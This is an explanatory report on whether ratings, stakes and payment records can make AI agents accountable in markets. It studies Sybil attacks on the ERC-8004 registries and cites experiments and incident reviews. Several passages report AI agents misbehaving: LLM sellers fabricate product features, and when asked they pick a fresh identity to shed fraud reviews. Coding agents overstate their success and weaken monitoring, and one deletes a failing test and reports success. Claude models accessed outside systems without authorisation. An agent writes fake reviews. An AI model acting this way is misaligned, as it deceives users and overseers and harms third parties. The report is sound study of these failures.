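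A platform could set *w* from experience, keeping most of the record after the kinds of change that have rarely affected ratings and little of it after a new model. It could also publish the date of every change, so users could compare the ratings before and after. Hashes would help catch changes that operators don't report. Even so, finding out whether a small edit did any harm might take more than a thousand ratings, and the people giving those ratings would be using the altered agent in the meantime.

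## Whether a bad rating deters an AI agent or its operator

A driver whose rating falls may lose his work. A bad rating will change how an AI agent behaves only if someone faces a similar loss. The running model is the least likely to face one, since a bad rating neither hurts it nor changes its weights, as Hu and colleagues point out. The company that trained the model may respond later, if it uses ratings in training. The operator is affected soonest, because fewer customers mean less income that month, and it can fix the problem by rewriting the agent's instructions or renting a better model.

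A low score can improve a market even if it deters nobody. Suppose a travel site lists two booking agents, one of which gets every fifth trip wrong, and customers who read the ratings choose the other. Fewer trips go wrong, even if the worse agent's operator never looks at its score. This effect is called selection, because bad agents lose business to better ones. Deterrence happens when the prospect of losing business makes an operator behave better.

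Selection, in which customers avoid badly rated agents, works even if an agent doesn't care about its rating. This makes it attractive for AI, though it starts only after some customers have had a bad experience. It works well against an agent that often makes small mistakes, but badly against one that behaves for a year and then takes its customers' deposits, because the money is gone by the time the ratings fall.

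A bad rating is a weaker deterrent to both an agent and its operator if the operator can whitewash the agent by bringing it back under a new name. Suppose that 100 of a site's 1,000 agents are cheats. Every month the site removes them all, and the next day their operators bring them back under new names, while 50 honest agents also join. Cheats then make up about a tenth of the market but two-thirds of the new names, so a sensible customer will avoid every newcomer, including the honest ones.

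### What free names cost

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done in the past. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

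With permanent names, players can sustain cooperation by following a simple rule: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can gain from cheating, drop the name and meet the next partner as a newcomer. Agreeing to end all cooperation for good after one betrayal would deter cheating in theory, but in a large population somebody will cheat by mistake, or because they enjoy causing trouble, in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse at once.

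A sturdier solution is to have newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. An established player then has a reason to protect its reputation, since starting over under a new name would mean being cheated as a newcomer again. If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time for this to work.

The average player then gets a fraction

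1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

of the points that full cooperation would bring, where *α* is the share of players who leave each round. That is 95% if a tenth leave and 86% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. As long as names are free, then, either honest newcomers suffer or cheats return unpunished. The loss also grows with turnover, which could be high among AI agents because launching one takes so little work.

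In practice, newcomers usually face milder terms. A new eBay seller may have to accept lower prices, and people who trade cards for the game Magic expect a newcomer to send his card first. A new AI agent could start with small jobs and a spending cap, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. In the model, though, such slow starts waste more than dues do, because a cap prevents work that an honest newcomer could have done well, while a discount benefits the customer.

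### When a restart is cheap

Suppose an operator makes an honest profit of 10 a month from an agent, and values next month's money at 0.95 of this month's. Staying honest is worth

10 + 9.5 + 9.03 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200.

The operator could instead keep the money customers have paid in advance and reopen under a new name. If the new name earns nothing for one month and then does as well as the old one, the operator loses 10 in future profit. If it earns nothing for *k* months, the loss is 200 × (1 − 0.95^*k*).

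| Months until the new name recovers | Future profit lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 53 |
| 12 | 92 |
| 24 | 142 |

If the advance payments come to 50, cheating is profitable whenever recovery takes five months or less. With a one-month recovery, the operator could take 50 a month, five times the honest profit, by repeatedly changing names. A 24-month recovery would deter this operator even if profit climbed steadily over those months instead of staying at zero, because the loss would still be about 88.

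So the deterrent is the time a newcomer needs to win customers, which is another form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. A platform that helps honest newcomers build a reputation within a month also helps cheats do the same.

### Why a good reputation can be worth cashing in

The example assumed that the operator could steal 50, but an agent with a better reputation handles more money, so its operator can steal more. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, compares the gain from stealing with the future business that a cheat gives up.

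The model splits reputation into level, which is how good the ratings are, and maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Both attract business, and each has a larger effect when the other is high, since few customers trust a perfect score from three people. In the simulations, both run from 0 to 1, and the amount of business is the square root of their product. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 attracts 0.3 units of business, while one with 0.9 for both attracts 0.9.

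In each period the agent can work honestly and earn a fee *f* on every unit of business. Or it can steal a share *θ* of that business, pay the cost of restarting, and begin again with almost no reputation. Future income counts for less, by a discount factor *β*. If reputation changes very slowly, an extra unit of business is worth *f* / (1 − *β*) to an honest agent, because the fee keeps coming in. To a thief it is worth *θ*, once. Ignoring stakes for now, a better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if

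*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 6% and assume that a dishonest agent can steal 70%. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit of business is worth 0.60 to an honest agent and 0.70 to a dishonest one, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same unit is worth 1.20 to an honest agent, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

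The agent may not cheat even as temptation grows, because restarting also has a drawback. It might stay honest while it is small, then exploit its reputation to cheat once it handles enough money. A platform in this position should watch its best-rated agents most closely. It could also reduce what they can steal, for example by holding each payment until the customer has received the work. The inequality is reliable only when reputation changes slowly. When ratings change faster in the simulations, temptation rises over some ranges of reputation and falls over others.

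A cheat may also do better to keep the old name, because one bad rating hardly changes the average of 10,000 good ones. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when cheats had to start again than when they kept part of their record. This is a reason for platforms to cancel a proven cheat's record instead of just adding another bad rating to it.

### Stakes and entry fees

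In the example with a one-month recovery, the operator steals 50 and loses 10, for a net gain of 40. A stake of more than 40 would make the theft unprofitable if the operator were certain to forfeit it. If the platform can prove only half of such thefts, the stake has to be more than 80.

An entry fee of more than 40 for each new name would also deter the operator, and the platform wouldn't need to prove anything. But honest newcomers would pay it too. One who expects to make 10 a month would still join, but one who expects to make 1 a month has a business worth at most 20 and would stay away. Friedman and Resnick also object that a fee large enough to deter rich players can shut out poor ones. A forfeitable bond avoids this if honest players get their money back, but someone must have the authority to decide who has misbehaved.

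Neither sum should be fixed. An agent with ten times the business could steal 500 and would lose 100 during a month without income, so a stake of 40 would make little difference. Gatta and colleagues set the stake as a share of the business the agent handles. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the staked money could have earned 3% per period elsewhere, a stake of about 14% stops temptation from growing with reputation.

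Stakes also make honest work less profitable. A stake of 80 that could have earned 1% a month elsewhere costs the operator 0.8 a month, or 8% of the honest profit in the example. In the model, agents that stay honest put less effort into quality as the stake rises, because each new customer is worth less to them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would reduce its cost to the operator.

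### Reputation penalties for AI sellers

These calculations assume a decision-maker who weighs gains against losses. An operator may do that, but it is less clear that a language model running a shop will. Several 2026 studies tested this by simulating markets in which AI agents are the sellers. No operator has money at risk in these simulations, so they show only how the models respond.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built markets from real brand catalogues, in which 30 AI sellers revised their product listings over six rounds. Sellers could claim features their products didn't have, such as waterproofing, and buyers preferred listings with more attractive features. The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind the best models of late 2026. In a preliminary test, sellers told to be honest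 still had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure.

The simulated platform could not check any claim. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and in each round it lowered a seller's reputation by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *r* is its current reputation, from 0 to 1, and the constant *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The platform does not penalize complaint rates up to *τ*, about 7.5%, because even honest sellers get some complaints. With *λ* at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of 0. Yang and colleagues made the penalty increase with reputation because they assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often when misled.

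Forgiving some complaints protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales. Under a flat penalty that forgave nothing, they kept 91%.

To find out whether the penalty changed what sellers did, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

| Penalty | Note added to the seller's instructions |
|---|---|
| No | None |
| No | A neutral note about organising its work |
| Yes | The same neutral note |
| Yes | A note, after its reputation fell, to reverse whatever it had changed |

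The penalty alone barely changed how many features sellers made up, even though sellers who got the neutral note could see their stars and sales and had been told in their instructions that sales depended on reputation.

Sellers fabricated much less when the note about reversing changes stayed in their memory. Compared with sellers that had the neutral note and no penalty, their fabrication rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower in the two models that had lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two. When the note appeared only in the round after a fall in reputation, sellers went back to lying once their reputation recovered.

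Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. The evidence for this is incomplete because the note included an instruction to reverse a change, and only sellers who had already lost reputation received it. The comparison with the neutral note shows that not just any reminder would have worked, but the sellers may still have been following an order instead of protecting their sales.

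Another comparison gives some support to the self-interest explanation. Some sellers read a reminder in every round that false claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, they often reasoned about this and still kept fabrication near 50%, compared with 6–31% for sellers who got the note after a fall. But the reminder only explained the consequences, while the note gave a direct instruction, so obedience could still explain the difference.

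Whichever explanation is right, the result suggests that an operator who saw sales fall could help by working out why and adding a similar note to the agent's instructions. The rating would then deter the operator, who would correct the agent. The study doesn't test whether operators would do this, or what would happen if they could take new names.

### Buyers who keep returning to cheats

Selection can work even if sellers don't respond to their scores, as long as buyers leave sellers with low ones. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a low reputation reduced a seller's sales by design. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, let AI buyers choose for themselves. GPT-5.1 acted as both the experts and the customers in a market similar to car repair, where an expert knows what a customer needs and the customer doesn't. Four experts competed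 for four customers over 16 rounds. Customers in some markets, but not others, could recognise an expert who had treated them before.

When instructed to maximise their own earnings, nearly all the experts planned to give customers with big problems the cheap treatment, which would not work. Customers who could recognise individual experts earned 55 in total per market, compared with 160 when they couldn't, even though recognition should have helped them avoid these experts. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. They kept going back to experts who had cheated them as long as the prices were low.

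When the experts had no stated objective, the effect reversed, and customers earned 184 with recognition and 103 without it. Erlei and Meub call the effects of reputation ambiguous. The experts' instructions mattered much more than reputation. Experts told to care only about fairness, or about the total earnings of both sides, rarely left a big problem untreated. In one-off markets, a rule requiring experts to solve the customer's problem prevented such under-treatment and brought every customer into the market.

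These buyers relied on their own past dealings and had no public ratings, so a visible score might have protected them better. But a 2.1-star score has little effect if the shopping software chooses mainly by price. When AI agents choose other agents, their operators may need to tell them to avoid sellers with poor records.

### A stake for AI sellers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested stakes in markets where GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A seller made $4 on an honest sale of a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or down.

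In half of the markets, a seller could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake. A buyer who received a worse product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the stake. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale. Misrepresented products made up about 13% of sales with ratings alone and 3% when stakes were available. Sellers and buyers both earned more with stakes.

The comparison doesn't test ratings fairly, though. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale under ratings alone. When stakes were available, it would have offered none and still cheated. The GPT-4o sellers were more honest than the profit motive would predict, and the experiment can't show how they would respond to ratings that affected their sales.

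Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers to imagine that they had received many bad reviews for fraud and could return under a new identity with a clean record. The sellers chose the new identity 63% of the time. The question described this option and offered only two answers, so the result is weak evidence that agents would think of whitewashing unprompted, though an operator might.

### When nobody answers for the agent

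*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a workshop where participants warned of a growing "traceability crisis". Agents now work across so many tools and organisations that it can be hard to find the person or company behind an action.

If a platform can't identify an agent's operator, it can't ban that person or help a victim sue. It can still require a stake, because it collects the money before anything goes wrong. But a stake of 80 will neither deter a theft of 5,000 nor compensate the victim. The platform would have to limit the money an anonymous agent handles to roughly the size of its stake, which would exclude the agent from most valuable work.

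Operators could also stay anonymous while remaining tied to their records. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each marketplace. The person chooses a name and seals it in the digital equivalent of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the person's identity and signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the name inside. It never learns the name, but it can refuse to sign a second envelope for the same person. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation because nobody has to distrust newcomers who have such a pseudonym. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, since one operator can run any number of agents. The intermediary would also have to stop people from getting extra pseudonyms through friends or new companies.

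If an agent has no operator and pays its own costs, deterrence depends on how the model responds to a penalty, and the experiments with AI sellers give little reason to rely on that. Selection could still remove badly rated agents, because an agent that lost its customers and its stake would run out of money for computing and stop running.

A bad rating deters only agents that need customers. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was contributing free code. It had no sales to lose and no stake to forfeit, so a one-star rating would not have harmed its anonymous operator.

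## Fake raters in the first markets for AI agents

An operator that needs customers has a reason to fake its ratings. Where accounts are free, it can do this by posing as many raters at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Such attacks appear to be common in the first open markets for AI agents, judging by the ratings there.

### Why some scores can't resist fakes

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric way of calculating reputation can withstand fake accounts. Traupman explains that a reputation system is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves every score the same, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. Symmetric here doesn't mean that both sides rate each other. An ordinary average is symmetric because it counts every rating equally, whoever gave it.

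A symmetric formula lets fake accounts earn the same scores as real members. Suppose a market has 50 members and Ana has the highest score. Bo opens 50 fake accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real members did. The two groups now have identical ratings, so a symmetric formula must give Bo's copy of Ana the same score as Ana. A cleverer symmetric formula doesn't help, because Bo can copy whatever pattern it rewards. A formula that gives everyone the same score is safe from this attack, but it can't distinguish good members from bad ones.

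The proof does not cover scores calculated from one particular person's position. Carla might count only ratings from people she has dealt with, and from people they have dealt with. Bo's fakes can praise each other endlessly without changing the scores she sees, because nobody she knows has dealt with them. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note that Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. The drawback is that an agent no longer has one public score. Carla and her neighbour may see different scores for it, and a newcomer who has dealt with nobody sees none.

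The proof also assumes that Bo can create as many accounts as he likes. A market that charges for accounts or checks identities can keep using a simple average and still make the attack too expensive, though not impossible in principle.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents, has been running since January 2026 on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together without a company in charge. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone can rate one from a wallet, an account that is free to open. The registries don't check raters' identities or start from anyone's trusted contacts.

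A rating consists of a number, the agent's identifier, the rater's wallet address and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". The rater can link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible in the ledger. QuickNode (2026), a company that runs a website for browsing the registry, explains that the software takes the rater's address from the transaction, so nobody can post a rating from someone else's wallet.

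The software's only check on the relationship between rater and agent is to block an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it. An owner can get round this by opening another wallet. The software doesn't check that the rater ever used the agent, or that the proof of payment is real.

The original proposal for *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required raters to register and to get permission from the agent they were rating. A later draft from Ethereum dropped the registration requirement but kept the permission requirement, while acknowledging that Sybil attacks were still possible. An agent's owner could give permission to his own fake raters. In the public discussion, one commenter urged the designers to drop the permission requirement because it discouraged feedback without stopping fakes. The version in use doesn't require permission, so an agent can't shut out unhappy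 customers, but strangers can attack an agent they have never used.

Clients rate agents, but agents have no way to rate them back. A client may be an agent with its own ratings, but those ratings describe its work for others, not its behavior as a client. Most raters don't seem to be registered agents, however. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that feedback came mostly from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely interacted with one another.

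### Who rates the agents

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
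| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum have no link to a description file. Almost 50,000 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share essentially the same description of a trading agent. Even the small shares in the table may be too high, because they are based on the services that agents list, whether or not those services work.

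There is also little evidence that the raters were customers. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Because raters might have paid without reporting it, Xiong and colleagues looked for payments on Base made with x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service as it requests it. They found that during the period, 93.8% of raters sent no payments of the kind x402 uses. Some may have paid in other ways or tried a free service, but it is unlikely that most did.

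A claimed proof of payment isn't a sign that a rating is real either. On Base, flagged raters left 92.6% of the ratings that included one, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The registry doesn't check the proof, so a faker can make one up.

The ratings are hard to compare because they don't share a unit or scale. On Base, the values under one label are revenue in dollars, with a median of about 1,660, while those under another are all zero. On Ethereum, some raters using the label "review" evidently scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. An average of all an agent's ratings may therefore mix dollar amounts with review scores. For the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the average scores on the two were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

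### How certain the flags are

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated raters by tracing where each rater's wallet got its first funds. A new wallet needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. If two raters' first funds came from the same wallet, directly or through a chain of other wallets, the researchers put them in the same group and flagged them.

A shared funder suggests that raters are coordinated, but it can have an innocent explanation. Many people get their first currency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet, so two strangers who used the same exchange could look coordinated. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. The flagged shares are therefore best read as the proportion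 of raters who might be coordinated.

The method can also miss fakes. The researchers separately found 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction. An attacker who funded each wallet from a different source would be even harder to detect.

The groups' behavior is often stronger evidence of fake ratings than their shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of these were exactly 70. Even if the wallets belonged to 20 different people, each would have had to write an average of more than a thousand ratings in three months, too many for anyone to have considered carefully. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those were scores of 100.

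Automated ratings can be honest. A monitoring company could use several wallets to check every day whether thousands of agents are online, and some of the common labels on Ethereum do concern uptime. But a score is misleading if it counts one company with 20 wallets as 20 sources. Flagged ratings also didn't always favor the agents. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised the average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

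The evidence that a few sources produced most of the ratings is therefore strong for BNB Smart Chain, fairly strong for Base, and weaker for Ethereum, where most ratings came from unflagged raters. It is unknown how many of the coordinated ratings were meant to deceive.

### The price of a better score

Faking a rating costs only the transaction fee, which is typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Suppose customers trust agents with an average of at least *τ* out of 100. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* can reach this threshold by adding

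*k* = *n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

fake ratings of 100, rounded up. With a threshold of 90, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four fakes, which would cost about a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain needs just one, mainly because agents have so few ratings. A longer record raises the price only in proportion. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 needs 1,000 fakes, or $2.70 on Base.

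That calculation assumes that no rating can exceed 100, but the registry accepts numbers of up to 39 digits, positive or negative. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Using the median instead of the average would stop this, since one extreme rating barely moves a median. The attacker would then need about as many fake ratings as there are genuine ones, but for this agent that would still cost only about $4 at Base's prices. QuickNode's website already ignores ratings outside 0 to 100, which also blocks the single extreme rating but not a large number of fake ratings within that range.

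The designers never meant people to rely on the average of all ratings. Anyone who asks the registry for a summary has to say which raters to include, and the designers expected other services to work out which raters deserve trust. That would make the score asymmetric, as Cheng and Friedman's result requires. Xiong and colleagues say that no such layer of services exists yet. Some services calculate their own scores, but these help only the services' own users.

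Cheap manipulation matters only if someone gains from it. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating. These payments don't show that customers chose the agents by their scores, and Xiong and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation has caused any losses.

### Ranking by payments instead of opinions

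*Anduin*, by researchers at the payments company Circle, ranks services by who pays for them instead of using ratings. Its data are 66 million x402 payments that about 163,000 buyers made to 50,000 providers from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

Anduin starts from the providers that a particular buyer already pays, because a provider could inflate a simple count of payments by paying itself from fake wallets, losing only the fees. Suppose Ada's agent has paid a weather service $4. Ben has paid the weather service $8 and a map service $8, and Cleo has paid each service $1. Ada has never used the map service, but Ben and Cleo, who use the same weather service as she does, have both paid for it.

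Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. In the simplest version, the map service's score for Ada is the most that could flow from her, through the weather service and its other customers, to the map service. Ben's and Cleo's pipes could carry $9 together, but Ada's carries only $4, so the score is 4. Several providers can reach the limit set by Ada's spending, so this version produces many ties. The version that did best widens Ada's pipe in proportion to the number of customers who connect her to the map service. Two customers connect them here, so the score is 8.

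Suppose a fraudster opens a new map service and creates a thousand fake buyers. The fakes can pay his service any amount, since he gets the money back. But to affect his score for Ada, they must also pay the weather service, and he doesn't get that money back. If the fakes pay the weather service $3 in total, they can raise his score to at most 3, however many of them there are.

The researchers tested this by using payments up to 21 June to rank providers for each buyer, then checking which new provider the buyer paid next. They compared Anduin with a count of all payments and with collaborative filtering, which here counts how many customers of the buyer's providers also pay the new one. They also calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at or near the top of every buyer's list.

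| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin ranks the right provider first for more than a fifth of buyers, which is far better than chance because the lists averaged 381 providers. Collaborative filtering does just as well, so Anduin's advantage is its resistance to attack. Faking first place costs 23 times as much under Anduin as under collaborative filtering, and that cost equals 20% of everything the tested buyers had spent. The advantage is smaller if the attacker only wants a place in the top 25, and targeted attacks are cheaper. Reaching first place for only the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

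### What payments leave out

The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. A fraudster could get round this by first selling something cheap and useful. If he owned the weather service, his fake buyers could pay both of his services and lose only the fees. In the best version of Anduin, each fake would also widen Ada's pipe by another $4. At the average fee the researchers use, 1.7 cents, he could add 4 to his score for about 3 cents and repeat this without limit. The simplest version would still cap the score at what Ada had spent, but it put the right provider first for only about 5% of buyers.

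The test also covers only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the data, those who came back within 30 days and tried an established provider that was new to them. Some of these buyers may not have been independent. If one operator runs many wallets that buy from the same list of services, each wallet's purchases will predict the others', regardless of the services' quality.

More fundamentally, the test measures whether Anduin predicts purchases, not whether the purchases were wise. Buyers pay before they see the result, and about half of the pairs of buyer and provider had only one payment between them. A single payment from a disappointed buyer still counts as a recommendation. Repeat business is a better sign of satisfaction, and the rankings became slightly more accurate when the researchers counted the days on which a buyer had paid. But even a loyal customer may not know that a service sells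 her data. New buyers get no rankings, and a new provider has no score for a given buyer until a customer of one of that buyer's providers tries it.

Circle also has a commercial interest in the idea. It issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use, and a reputation system built on such payments gives businesses another reason to make them. The payments are on public ledgers, so other researchers can check the analysis.

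One of the paper's arguments against ratings is that voluntary ones are scarce. It cites Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000, but they count 155,300. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may be the number of raters on the three blockchains, which is 3,767, or the number of ratings on Ethereum alone, which is 3,058. Few of the ratings are credible, but about 12,000 would remain even without the flagged ones.

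### What verified accounts would solve

A central platform could deal with much of this by checking who its customers are and accepting ratings only from people who have paid. Bo would then need 50 real people to build his copy of the market. Payments would also leave a record the platform could check itself, unlike the proofs raters attach on ERC-8004.

Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend that the open registry limit the influence of each person or organisation instead of each wallet. They suggest grouping wallets by funder or by verified identity. Grouping by funder could leave thousands of customers of one exchange sharing a single vote, and attackers would soon learn to use several funders. Verified identities avoid both problems but require a verifier, which an open registry was meant to make unnecessary.

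The verified identity would have to be the operator's, as with permanent pseudonyms. If a company ran 500 agents that all rated the same supplier, the platform could average their ratings and count the average as one rating.

Verification would also help reduce retaliation against raters. ERC-8004 publishes each rating with the rater's address, so an operator can look up whether that address has paid the operator. A platform can instead check raters' identities privately and publish only average ratings.

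A verified customer can still lie for money. Suppose an agent charges $1 a task and the platform keeps 20 cents. An operator who reimburses friends for buying tasks gets 80 cents back, so a five-star rating from a real, paying customer costs 20 cents plus the cost of the work. That is at least 74 times the price of a fake rating on Base, but 500 such ratings would still cost only about $100. Finding 500 people willing to take part is harder, and each additional person makes it more likely that someone reports the scheme.

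Users also have to trust a central platform to count ratings honestly, even though it earns money from the agents it lists. Xiong and colleagues could examine every rating on ERC-8004 without asking permission. On a private platform, outsiders could run the same checks only if the company gave them the data.

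## What users can judge about an AI agent, and what happens when it is trained on their ratings

Even a real, paying customer with no reason to lie can rate only what she sees. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to cut her computing bill. She can see that it was polite, that it took ten minutes and that next month's bill is lower. If it saved the money by switching off her nightly backups and assured her that nothing important had changed, she will probably give it five stars. She may not learn about the backups until a disk fails a year later.

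A customer can judge an agent's speed, tone and obvious failures as well as anyone, and these matter to the next customer, so her rating has some value. But ratings are much weaker evidence about errors that look like successes, failures too rare for most customers to encounter, and harm to people outside the exchange.

### Errors that look like success

Programming agents keep detailed records, so researchers can compare what an agent did with what it told the user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the AI research group that published the work. A language model checked each record for two kinds of misconduct. In 1.8% of the public sessions, the agent severely oversold its success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. In 1.9%, it severely weakened the monitoring or review of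 its work without permission. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.1% and zero.

One agent was assigned to convert a set of software tests. It deleted a failing test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted. A user who read only that message would have had no reason to give the agent a low rating.

An agent can even get higher ratings by hiding its failures. Suppose two agents each fail at 10% of their tasks. One admits every failure and gets 90% positive ratings, while the other conceals half of its failures and gets 95%. By the formula used earlier to compare two agents, a platform would need about 430 ratings of each to be confident that the second agent scores higher. Collecting more ratings would only strengthen the mistaken conclusion that the second agent is better.

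Public complaints give a rough idea of what users notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 1.2% as tampering with tests and 0.4% as hidden backdoors. We would expect this pattern if people mostly complain about what they can see, but tampering may also be less common, and nobody has verified the reports.

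A platform could catch some hidden errors by asking for a second rating a month later. This would work for a traveller whose hotel turned out to have no booking in her name, but not for the shop owner, whose disk hasn't failed yet and who therefore doesn't know that the agent switched off the backups. An outcome record that logs the agent's actions would show this error on the first day.

### One failure in 10,000

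Imagine an agent that does 9,999 tasks well and wipes a customer's files in the next one. If the satisfied customers all give five stars and the unlucky one gives one star, the average falls by

(5 − 1) / 10,000 = 0.0004 stars.

A site that shows two decimal places would still display 5.00. If it averaged only the last 500 ratings, about 95% of those averages would include no failure.

Reading an agent's bad reviews is a much better way to find problems than watching its average rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, detecting a difference of 0.0004 stars between two agents would take about 35 million ratings of each. One detailed complaint from a customer who lost her files is enough to start an investigation.

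The absence of such a complaint is less informative. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, a platform needs *n* clean tasks in a row, where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly *n* = 3 / *p*.

For one failure in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tasks, and a new model behind the same name starts the count again.

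The platform needs more tasks when some customers leave no rating, as it does when comparing two agents. If only 15% of failures lead to a bad rating, it needs about 200,000 tasks without a bad rating. No number of tasks is enough if customers can't see the failure.

Star ratings also limit how much a severe failure can lower an agent's score. Suppose one agent destroys $100,000 worth of data once in 10,000 tasks, while another wastes $20 of a customer's time once in 100. The first costs an average of $10 a task and the second 20 cents. But if every failure earns one star and every other task earns five, the first agent averages 4.9996 stars and the second 4.96, so the site ranks the far more dangerous agent higher.

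Anthropic's search for a handful of serious incidents gives an idea of the work needed to find rare failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

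Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the one containing the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and no others as serious. User ratings would not have revealed these cases, because the organisations whose systems Claude entered were not its users.

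### People outside the exchange

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent for 200 fake reviews of his restaurant, and it writes them promptly. He gives it five stars, though he would probably have given one star to an agent that refused. If the agent rates users on how clear and polite they are, it gives him five stars too. The reviews deceive diners and take customers from the honest restaurant next door, but the diners and that restaurant don't get to rate anyone.

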